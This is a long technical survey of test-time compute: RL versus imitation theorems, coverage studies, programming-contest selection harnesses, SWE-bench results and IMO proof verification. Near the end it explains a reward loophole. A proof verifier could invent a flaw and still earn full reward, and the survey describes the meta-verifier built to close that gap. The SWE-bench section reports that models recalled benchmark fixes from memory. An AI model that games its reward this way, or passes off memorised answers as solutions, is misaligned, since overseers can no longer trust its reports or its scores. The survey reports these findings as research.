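The argument starts from how much computation an answer requires. Take the expression (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. It simplifies to 1, but GPT-4o and Claude never gave that answer when they had to respond immediately. They did much better when they wrote out the steps, because each written step gives the model more computation for the next. Theoretical work on transformers supports this premise, though some of its strongest results assume unlimited memory.

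Xiang and colleagues then claim that people don't find solutions to hard problems in the order they write them down. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns around one point of a finite set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on. Contestants had to show that some starting line makes every point a pivot infinitely often. The solution fits in a few sentences and starts with a line that splits the points roughly in half, but nobody would see why that line is useful before working out how the windmill behaves. Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved it, and many of the others tried standard geometric tools that don't help.

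The next premise is that the windmill solution is easy to find online, but accounts of why the standard tools fail are rare. A model trained on published solutions therefore has to produce the clever first line without first writing any of the exploration that leads to it. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is the same difficulty as giving the value of the expression at π without any steps, only one level up. An ordinary chain of thought doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model can't find the chain itself.

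It follows that a model should write the exploration too. Xiang and colleagues cite results on HARP, a benchmark of competition problems, as evidence that this works. Most models wrote solutions about as long as human ones. The o1 models did much better, and their lead generally grew with the difficulty of the problems. These results fit the argument, but OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, so differences in data or training could also explain the lead.

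The last step of the argument is that reinforcement learning can improve a search that a model writes out, so a generator that still gains from an outer program may need only more training to replace it. R1-Zero supports the claim that a model can learn to explore from rewards alone, but it weakens the premise about training data because it needed no special collection of search traces. The argument also includes no estimate of how much training would be enough. In Jones's Hex experiments, training could replace search at a steady exchange rate on one small board, but no comparable rate exists for mathematical reasoning. R1 still gained from voting, which shows that the training of early 2025 had not gone far enough to replace the outer program.

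### A theorem about learning with and without verification

A developer can use imitation or reward to teach a model to search within its own output. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions reward works better, and that its advantage grows with the length of the output.

"Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal" calls a method "verifier-free" if it fine-tunes a model on n correct solutions from an expert, which may be a person, a search program or a stronger model. A "verifier-based" method instead takes n samples from the base model and learns from labels that score each one. The labels can come from a simple comparison with an answer key, so R1 counts as verifier-based even though it uses no verifier when answering.

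H is the test-time budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may write. The reward is 0 at every token until the output contains the correct solution and 1 at every token after that, so the total reward is higher the sooner the model finds the solution. With H = 1,000, a model that finds it after 300 tokens earns about 700, one that needs 900 earns about 100, and one that fails earns nothing.

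The theorem makes two assumptions about the base model. One is heterogeneity: the model's solutions to the same problem vary widely in length, for example from 300 to 900 tokens. Setlur and colleagues measure heterogeneity by adding up, over all positions in the output, how much the expected future reward varies with the choice of the next token. They call the square root of this sum σ.

The other assumption is anti-concentration. On every problem, the base model must have at least some constant probability c of producing a solution whose reward exceeds its own average by σ√κ, where σ is the standard deviation of its rewards and κ measures how far the best expert departs from the base model. Variation alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 95% of a model's attempts at a problem earn a reward of 600 and the rest earn 0. The average is 570 and the standard deviation is about 131. With κ = 0.5,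 some attempts would have to earn more than about 660, but none do, so the model has no attempts much better than usual to learn from.

Under heterogeneity, any imitation method can fall short of the expert by an amount on the order of H/√n in the worst case. The expert's solutions are all correct, but some are quick and others roundabout, and the learner has no labels showing which to prefer. With enough data for its labels and with anti-concentration, a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most about H/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the amount of data n grows in step with the budget H, so that n = H, these shortfalls become √H and a constant, which is the square-root-of-H gap. The imitator's shortfall is then about 10 tokens' worth of reward at H = 100 and about 100 at H = 10,000, while the verifier-based method's stays near 1.

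The maximum reward is about H, so a gap of √H falls from 10% of the maximum at H = 100 to 1% at H = 10,000. The theorem gives a lower bound, so the true gap may be larger, but the theorem alone doesn't imply that the difference in the percentage of problems solved grows with H. It also proves this gap only for some base models and experts.

The verifier-based method in the proof trains a verifier on the labelled samples and then fine-tunes the language model to score well with it, so the resulting model answers without the verifier. Setlur and colleagues say they do not study the difference between training a model to search and wrapping it in a search program. Their theorem therefore supports using verification at some stage, but it gives no reason to think that a system needs a verifier when it answers. If anything, it supports R1's approach of using one only in training.

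### The tests on mathematics and against s1

Setlur and colleagues first tested the prediction on an artificial task in which GPT-2 XL, a small language model, had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. Reinforcement learning's lead over imitation grew as they increased the token budget and the training data together. For mathematics, they used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For the imitation method, they fine-tuned a model on traces in which several wrong solutions came before a right one. For the verifier-based method, they used best-of-N with a trained verifier instead of reinforcement learning, which would have needed too much compute at long output lengths. On MATH, best-of-N matched imitation with about an eighth of the tokens per question.

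The results also depended on the theorem's conditions, as predicted. Imitation beat best-of-N by 2.1 points on problems where the base model's solutions varied little. Best-of-N led by 2.6 points on problems with moderate variation and by 4.7 points on those with the most. About a quarter of the base model's correct solutions that the researchers examined exceeded the average by the required margin.

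Setlur and colleagues then tested s1, a model that Muennighoff and colleagues released in 2025. It was trained to imitate reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Thinking model, and a technique called budget forcing controls how long it reasons. They compared it with best-of-N over short answers (512 tokens for MATH problems and 1,024 for AIME 2024). With the same total number of generated tokens, best-of-N was more accurate across the budgets they tried, up to 4,096 tokens on MATH and 16,384 on AIME.

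This result is harder to interpret than the theorem because the test changed both the training signal and where the search took place. The winning system used its verifier while answering, and s1 used no verifier at any stage. Comparing s1 with the same base model after reinforcement learning, with both answering without a verifier, would have tested the theorem's claim about training more directly.

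DeepSeek's results seem to contradict the theorem, but the theorem compares methods when the expert stays fairly close to the base model. The 32-billion-parameter model that imitated R1 scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the one that learned from rewards scored 47.0%. R1 was a much larger and stronger teacher and had been trained with an answer key, so its student imitated reasoning that verification had already improved.

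### Does training extend what a model can solve?

R1's score on AIME may have risen because training taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before, or because training taught it to give reliably the answers it had previously found only once in many attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish between these explanations by measuring coverage with different numbers of samples, k.

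They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement on checkable answers. Most of their mathematical tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models scored higher with one sample per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of samples, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

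A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its coverage is 5% with one sample and 99.9% with 128. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its coverage rises to 45% with one sample but can't exceed 50% with 128.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and saved the model at several points during training. The table gives its results on 821 similar problems held out from training.

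| Training steps | Solved with one sample | Solved within 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy with one sample rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on these problems, and coverage fell by 4.4. This looks much like overfitting. Five other reinforcement algorithms gave results similar to those in the table.

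The trained models rarely solved problems that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of them. In a test on just two problems, Yue and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more typical outputs.

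A model that makes hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by accident, so Yue and colleagues read the correct solutions to the hardest GSM8K school word problems that each model could solve. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The hardest AIME problems are more relevant to the claim, but the researchers could check only six for each model. The base model had valid reasoning on five and the trained model on four.

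Reduced variety accounts for part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples, presumably because R1's outputs contained approaches that the base model would almost never have produced.

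Reaching the base model's 69.1% would require an exact verifier and enough computation for 256 samples. The trained model gets 28.3% from one sample without a verifier, so training has moved about a third of the possible gain from selection into the model. But a developer with an exact verifier and plenty of computation may do better with the base model or a lightly trained one. Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this trade-off in 2021, when longer training improved their generator's single answers but reduced its coverage.

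### Replies from longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more reinforcement learning could eventually overtake its base model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that supporters of prolonged training say it can, because a model that trains for long enough on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning task can discover new solutions and then reinforce them. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* gives ProRL (2025) as the example of this approach. The table above is evidence against simply adding steps on the same 2,000 problems, so task variety probably matters as much as duration. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps but gave no coverage figures for the base model, so the results can't settle the question.

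Other replies change the conditions of the test. The *Primer* lists RL-PLUS, which adds solutions from outside the model during training. It also lists two proposals to measure success differently, one of which lets the model interact with an environment over several turns. Each may be right about its own setting without contradicting what Yue and colleagues found in theirs.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026) posed a more direct challenge by tracking individual problems through training, not just the total number solved. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve others that the base model had solved. The total fell because these losses increasingly offset the gains. A decline in coverage therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new.

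The same work grouped problems by how many of eight attempts succeeded and trained separate models on different groups. Training on the problems with no successes raised coverage above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks, while training on easier groups could lower it. Much of the narrowing therefore seems to come from training a model on problems it can already solve.

That result is plausible because a model that fails a problem eight times may well solve it later. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, it fails eight times in a row about 66% of the time. But a question on which every attempt fails gives the usual update no signal, and this is a real difficulty for much harder problems. At a 0.1% chance per attempt, all 16 attempts in a group like R1-Zero's fail more than 98% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues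 that standard training stays within the base model's limits because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no successful example to reinforce, and that a curriculum, which controls the problems a model meets as it learns, can take the model past those limits.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) is closer to the view of Yue and colleagues. It argues that reinforcement learning without outside exploration mostly redistributes probability among solutions the base model already produces. When a model is about equally likely to use a right or a wrong approach, a small batch of samples can push it towards the wrong one, after which it rarely tries the right one. The paper proposes letting the model concentrate on fewer approaches to easy problems while preserving variety on those at the edge of its ability.

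The two sides may disagree more in wording than in substance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that modest gains on single steps compound over a long solution. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time. It succeeds in about 0.08% of attempts and has less than a one-in-five chance of succeeding at least once in 256 samples. If training on easier problems raises the rate per step to 90%, the model succeeds in about 12% of attempts. It now regularly solves a problem that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

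On this account, sharpening a model's existing skills lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before, when the problems are long and the skills carry over between them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* similarly concludes that reinforcement learning mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds and may produce new abilities near the edge of its competence. Yue and colleagues used fairly small models and short training runs, so their experiments are good evidence about that kind of training but much weaker evidence of a general limit.

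## Programming: hand-built selection against learned self-testing

DeepSeek-R1 couldn't run code while it answered, so it could check its work only by rereading it. A model that can run code has a stronger check because it can execute its own program and look at the output. An outer program can use the same check to choose among many candidates. OpenAI built both kinds of system and concluded in February 2025 that learned self-testing had made its hand-built selection unnecessary.

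A programming contest problem consists of a description, limits on time and memory, and a few example inputs with their correct outputs. Contestants send their programs to an official grader, which runs them on hidden tests. A program that fails an example is almost certainly wrong, but one that passes them all may still fail on unusual inputs or run too slowly on large ones.

### A million programs and ten submissions

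*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) describes the system that began large-scale hand-built selection. Fewer than 1% of the programs AlphaCode's models wrote passed even the example tests, so the harness sampled up to a million programs per problem. To vary them, it had the models write half in Python and half in C++, and gave them random topic labels and difficulty ratings.

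The harness then ran every program on the examples and discarded the roughly 99% that failed. No program passed for about a tenth of the problems. For others, thousands passed, but Li and colleagues allowed only ten submissions per problem.

Many of the surviving programs were versions of the same solution. A separately trained model therefore wrote new test inputs, and the harness grouped programs that gave identical outputs on them. This step doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, because it only compares the programs with one another. The harness submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, which amounts to majority voting on how programs behave.

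The largest model solved 21.0% of a set of 117 new problems with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Extra samples brought no improvement without the filter, and even with filtering and grouping, the results stayed far below coverage. In simulated contests on Codeforces, AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the field and earned an estimated rating of 1238.

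Each tenfold increase in samples added only a few points, but larger models gained more from it. A better model could therefore need far fewer samples, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) reported such a reduction. AlphaCode 2 used the much stronger Gemini Pro and needed about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's results with a million. It also had a new learned verifier, which picked the best program from each of the ten largest groups, so the stronger generator may not explain the whole reduction. Selection still took place outside the generator, but a better model had already replaced much of the sampling.

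### The procedure behind o1-ioi

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares three OpenAI systems. The first, o1, could write and run code while answering. The second, o1-ioi, was o1 with further training on programming, placed in a harness built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The third, o3, was o1's successor and had much more training.

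The olympiad has six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has several subtasks, and the easier ones often limit the size of the input, so a slow program might earn points on lists of up to 100 numbers but not on lists of a million. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask.

The harness for o1-ioi worked as follows:

1. It made a separate version of the problem for each subtask and drew 10,000 programs for each one. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 10,000 per problem.)
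2. It had the model write programs that generate random test inputs, and other programs that check whether an input obeys the subtask's rules. It kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, and collected 256 inputs this way.
3. It ran all the candidates on these inputs and grouped those whose outputs matched every time.
4. It scored each candidate with a learned verifier and took account of errors on the generated inputs and failures on the public tests. A group's score was the average for its members, minus a penalty for each program it had already submitted from that group.
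5. It submitted the top program from the top group for each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, and stopped working on a subtask once it had full marks.

The researchers chose the weights in step 4 by simulating earlier olympiads. The harness also used the official grader's results during the contest. For example, if a program had earned full marks on lists of up to 100 numbers, any correct program for longer lists had to agree with it on the short ones. The harness could therefore reject a candidate that disagreed without using a submission.

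| System | Submissions per problem | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random selection | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, 50 of 1,024 samples | 50 | 395.64 |

With its full selection procedure, o1-ioi placed at the 49th percentile, below the gold-medal threshold of about 360 points. The procedure scored 57 points more than random selection, while submitting every sample scored 206 more. The procedure therefore achieved only a little over a quarter of the possible gain over random selection.

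On Codeforces, the researchers measured the effect of adding selection in stages.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Most of the gain from selection, 285 of 407 points, came from running the public tests. This is surprising because o1-ioi could run code itself, yet it must have been returning many programs that failed tests it could have run. Its successor scored 510 points higher than o1-ioi did with the full selection procedure. Codeforces ratings resemble chess Elo ratings, in which that lead corresponds to an expected score of about 95%.

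### How o3 tested its own programs

When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, much simpler program and compared their outputs. The second program used brute force, trying every possibility, so it was too slow to submit but easier to get right.

A brute-force program can find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list by adding up every run. This takes 21 sums for a list of six numbers, but about 20 billion for a list of 200,000. A fast program can find the answer in one pass, but a common mistake makes it return 0 when all the numbers are negative. On the list −3, −1, −2, the brute-force program returns −1 and the faulty fast program returns 0, which exposes the error.

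El-Kishky and colleagues show one of o3's own tests. It generates random strings of up to four letters, using only "a" and "b", and compares the fast program with the brute-force one in at most 30 cases. The two programs agreed in all of them.

Checking a program against a brute-force solution is better than grouping programs by their outputs, because a mistake that most candidates share produces a large group. The brute-force program supplies an independent answer, so it can expose a shared mistake. The harness for o1-ioi had a comparable reference only after the official grader had accepted a program for an easier subtask.

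The technique also shows how a model can create a generation-verification gap for itself. A correct slow program is easier to write than a correct fast one, so the model can verify the fast program by comparing its outputs with the slow program's. But tests on tiny inputs can't reveal that the fast program is too slow on large ones. If the model has misread the problem, both programs may also make the same mistake.

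It is hard to say how much this contributed to o3's rating because the researchers don't report how often o3 tested itself this way or how well it did without running code.

### Did o3 replace the harness?

El-Kishky and colleagues call the techniques o3 learned a "more than adequate replacement" for the clustering and selection built for o1-ioi. "Replacement" is fair, since the o3 system had no separate prompts for subtasks, no grouping and no learned verifier.

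But at the olympiad, an outer program still chose which solutions to submit. It sampled 1,024 solutions per problem from o3, ranked them by how much computation o3 had used on each, and submitted the top 50 to the official grader. The score counted the best result on each subtask. This is still external sampling, with a very crude selection rule and an exact check against the hidden tests. The results include no olympiad score for a single run of o3, so they can't show that a single run replaced the outer program.

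The two models also differed in ways unrelated to selection. OpenAI gave o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and the o3 version tested on the olympiad problems was newer than the one tested on Codeforces and had more recent training data. The researchers confirmed that the olympiad took place after the training data ended, and they searched for leaked problems. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain o3's result, but better general knowledge of algorithms plausibly could.

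The score of 362 is roughly what a perfect selector could have earned from o1-ioi's samples. o3 scored 33 points more with 50 submissions. Better selection alone would not have closed that gap, so o3 must have written programs that were missing from o1-ioi's far larger pool. Self-testing may be part of the reason, since a model that finds a bug can fix it, whereas a selector can only reject the program. More training could have had the same effect without any self-testing.

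Running o3's 1,024 samples through the old selection procedure would have been a more direct test. If the score had barely changed, o3 would have had little left to gain from hand-built selection. El-Kishky and colleagues don't report this experiment, but researchers at NVIDIA later ran a similar one on another reasoning model.

### Selection still helps an open model

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. They sampled 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks at the 2025 olympiad, then tried several ways to choose 50 submissions per problem.

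| Selection method | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Groups with the most common outputs first | 314.22 |
| GenCluster | 446.75 |

The rule used for o3, submitting the programs with the longest reasoning, did worse than random selection. Samadi and colleagues note that long reasoning can reflect confusion as well as care. The result may not apply to o3, but it makes the rule a less likely explanation for o3's high score. AlphaCode's method of starting with the largest groups also did no better than random selection. Correct programs are rare on problems this hard, so the largest groups may consist of programs that share a mistake.

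GenCluster, the researchers' own method, groups programs much as o1-ioi's harness did, using 100 test inputs. The program with the longest reasoning in each group then represents that group in ten matches against randomly chosen opponents, and gpt-oss-120b judges which program in each match is better. GenCluster ranks the groups by wins and submits programs from the top groups in turn. Choosing the representatives at random lowered the score to 406.49, so reasoning length was more useful within a group than across the whole pool.

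GenCluster is a shared-weights system because the same model writes the programs and test generators and makes the judgements. Its harness scores nearly 150 points more than random selection, enough to pass the gold threshold of 438.3. That gap is large, but small differences between methods mean little because the figures for 5,000 samples come from a single run.

GenCluster used 7.3 billion tokens to generate its roughly 195,000 programs and another 7.3 billion for the tournament. It scored 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask, and using a hundred times as many added about 114 points.

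### Correction with the grader's feedback

A harness can also use the grader's verdicts to produce better programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) introduces GenCorrect, which does this in five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem. The harness picks ten that differ from one another and submits them, and the grader returns their scores on every subtask. The next prompt includes the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs to build on. The five rounds use all 50 submissions that the olympiad allows.

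Ficek and colleagues tested two models they had trained for programming contests. Nano-CC uses 3 billion parameters for each token and was trained first on another model's solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Ultra-CC uses 55 billion and went through only the first of these stages. For both models, the training examples included improving an earlier solution. The table shows their average scores on the 2025 olympiad.

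| Model | One attempt | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC | 291 | 361 | 468 |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 344 | 502 |

The full procedure added 177 points to Nano-CC's single-attempt score and 198 to Ultra-CC's. Specialised training had raised Nano-CC's single-attempt score by 161 points, from 130 to 291, so the procedure added slightly more than the training did. Ficek and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b earned about 244 points in one attempt and roughly 200 more with GenCluster.

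Both models gained most in rounds 2 to 5. Some of this gain must come from the extra programs and submissions that each round adds. Ficek and colleagues didn't run five rounds without feedback, but results from a second contest suggest that the feedback matters. At the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams, the grader reports only whether a program passes every test. There, Nano-CC went from 8.6 of the 12 problems after one round to 9.4, and Ultra-CC from 9.0 to 9.6, and both soon stopped improving. Part of the difference may be that the unsolved problems were too hard.

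A single-run system with a tool for submitting programs could in principle use the same feedback, but it would have to try programs one after another, while GenCorrect works on 200 candidates at a time.

Ficek and colleagues then unofficially entered a modified Ultra-CC system in the 2026 olympiad while the contest was under way. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants, but ran on up to 760 graphics processors. It scored 535.4 out of 600, above both the gold threshold of 361.12 and the best human score of 498.27. Ficek and colleagues say no AI system had previously beaten the top human on an olympiad's problems.

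To prepare for the contest, they stored the model's weights at lower precision. This reduced its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from about 356 to 317 but let it generate text 3.7 times as fast. They accepted the lower score because they judged that the harness would benefit more from extra candidates than from better ones. They also expanded the last round to 1,000 programs per problem and chose among them with a method based on GenCluster.

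It's unclear how much the larger final round helped, because the live result was within the range of five later runs of the standard procedure, which scored from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. Ficek and colleagues give no single-attempt score for the 2026 problems, so the gain over the bare model is known only for 2025.

Stronger models catch up with older harnesses. In the tests by Ficek and colleagues, GLM-5.2, an open model from 2026, earned about 396 points on the 2025 problems in one attempt. This was more than gpt-oss-120b earned using GenCluster with 50 programs per subtask, but less than it earned with 5,000. The 2025 problems were already public when GLM-5.2 came out, which may have helped its score.

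### Single attempts and selection in software repair

This kind of catching up has a longer record in software repair. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems that users or developers reported in open-source Python projects. The model edits the project's code, and hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

A single attempt here is usually one run with tools. In one example from Anthropic, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a script that reproduced the reported bug, changed the code and reran the script to check whether the bug was gone. This resembles o3's self-testing, but self-testing doesn't always come from training alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added a prompt instruction for the model to write its own tests before attempting the problem.

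In 2025, Anthropic also published scores with outer selection, in which a harness ran several attempts in parallel, discarded any that broke the project's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. The table combines the results on Anthropic's release pages for Claude 4 and Sonnet 4.5 with scores for other models from secondary sources. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet results come from *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* and cover 489 of the 500 problems. The scores for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, and those for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from Digital Applied (2026).

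| Claude model | One attempt | Parallel attempts with selection |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 81.4% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | – |
| Fable 5 | 95% | – |

Later models' single-attempt scores did overtake earlier models' scores with selection, but not always at the next release. Sonnet 4 passed 3.7 Sonnet's score with selection after three months. Sonnet 4.5 fell short of both Claude 4 models' scores with selection, which Opus 4.5 passed six months after Claude 4's release. Opus 4.6 still trailed Sonnet 4.5's 82.0% with selection, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 had passed it by June 2026.

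Selection didn't clearly become less useful as the models improved. It added between 4.8 and 7.5 points, fixing 18% to 27% of the problems that a single attempt failed. Developers who wanted the best result therefore still benefited from the harness throughout 2025. Anthropic doesn't state on its pages how many attempts it used, so the extra compute required is unknown.

The 2026 scores in the table have no matching scores with selection. According to Digital Applied, Fable 5's scores are averages over five trials with default sampling, so they measure a typical single attempt and don't measure whether selecting among those trials would still have helped.

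Changes in the set-up also affect the comparison. Anthropic dropped a planning tool after 3.7 Sonnet and changed the prompt for some later models. When the research group Epoch AI upgraded its own harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

The benchmark had also become unreliable by then. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that models from three companies, Claude Opus 4.5 among them, could reproduce original fixes or details of the problem descriptions from memory.

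These flaws cast the most doubt on the highest scores. A model that solves 95% of the 500 problems fails only about 25, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. It is hard to guess unstated requirements that often without having seen the original fixes. Fable 5 may therefore lead Sonnet 4.5 with selection partly because it saw those fixes in training.

SWE-bench Pro is a harder alternative, on which The Decoder reports single-model scores of 80.3% for Fable 5, 69.2% for Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI first recommended it as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are also broken. Some of those tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, which would inflate scores for both single attempts and selected ones.

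## Olympiad proofs without an automatic checker

In the programming contests, a harness could rely on a grader that ran every submitted program. No such grader exists for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, so a checker has to follow the argument and can make the same mistakes as the writer. Most work on this problem has centred on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. AI systems narrowly missed a gold medal there in 2024, and some earned full marks in 2026.

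### Why a right answer doesn't show a right proof

Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the first n odd numbers. It might work out 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and answer n². The answer is right, but the model hasn't proved it. Generalizing from examples can also give a wrong answer. For instance, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41².

A reward for matching an answer key does not distinguish a correct guess from a proof. Many olympiad problems have no answer to match, because they state a result and ask for a proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. Asking such a model to mark its own proofs gains little, because its generation-verification gap is close to zero.

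### From a formal checker to plain language

Google DeepMind avoided the difficulty in 2024 with AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean, so an exact verifier could guide the search and label large amounts of training data. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry problems, together finished one point below the gold threshold at the 2024 olympiad.

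For the formal route, people had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and the search took a lot of computation. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, considered Google's 2025 result much more impressive because a single model achieved it within the time limit and without the translation.

That year Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold, with models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's system worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, as the students did, without tools or internet access. Scientific American reports that three former medallists graded its proofs, which OpenAI posted online.

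The olympiad's own graders certified Google DeepMind's proofs, but the grading of AI entries that year was fairly informal. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking graders to mark proofs on the spot. Students' work, by contrast, is graded using confidential marking schemes and long discussion.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both presented their systems as single models, but that description doesn't specify how many attempts each model made. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that Deep Think, the version of Gemini it used, explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. It also gave the model a curated set of worked solutions and some general hints, according to company statements collected in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

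OpenAI disclosed less. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* quotes OpenAI describing a general-purpose reasoning model that used substantial test-time compute. OpenAI's announcement did not explain how this compute was split between longer reasoning and parallel attempts. So neither result is evidence that one chain of reasoning was enough, and Google's clearly involved more than one.

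Soon afterwards, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) showed that an outer program could get the same result from publicly available models. The program has a model write a proof, check it and revise it in separate calls. It solved five of the six problems with each of three models.

| Model | Best of 32 samples | With checking and revision |
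|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

Selecting from 32 finished proofs was much less effective than revising them. The pipeline also used carefully designed prompts, so revision may not account for the whole difference. Still, these models could evidently find and repair many of their own errors when a program prompted them to.

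### Training a model to mark proofs

Shao and colleagues wanted the model to do this without being told. To build a verifier first, they collected 17,503 proof problems from Art of Problem Solving, a contest mathematics website, and had a model write proofs and revise them several times. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 if the proof was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had small errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw.

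The verifier, itself a language model, reads a problem and a proof, lists any flaws and gives a score. Shao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement with a reward of

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s is the experts' score and s′ the verifier's. A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the experts scored 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5.

This reward has a loophole because it doesn't depend on the list of flaws. Suppose the third step of a proof is invalid. A verifier could accept that step, flag a valid fifth step instead, score the proof 0 and still earn the full reward, because the score is correct. Anyone who used its comments to revise the proof would be working on the wrong step.

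To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the flaws reported in the verifier's analysis exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. They trained it on experts' ratings of earlier analyses. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that inventing a flaw lowered the verifier's reward even when it had scored the proof correctly.

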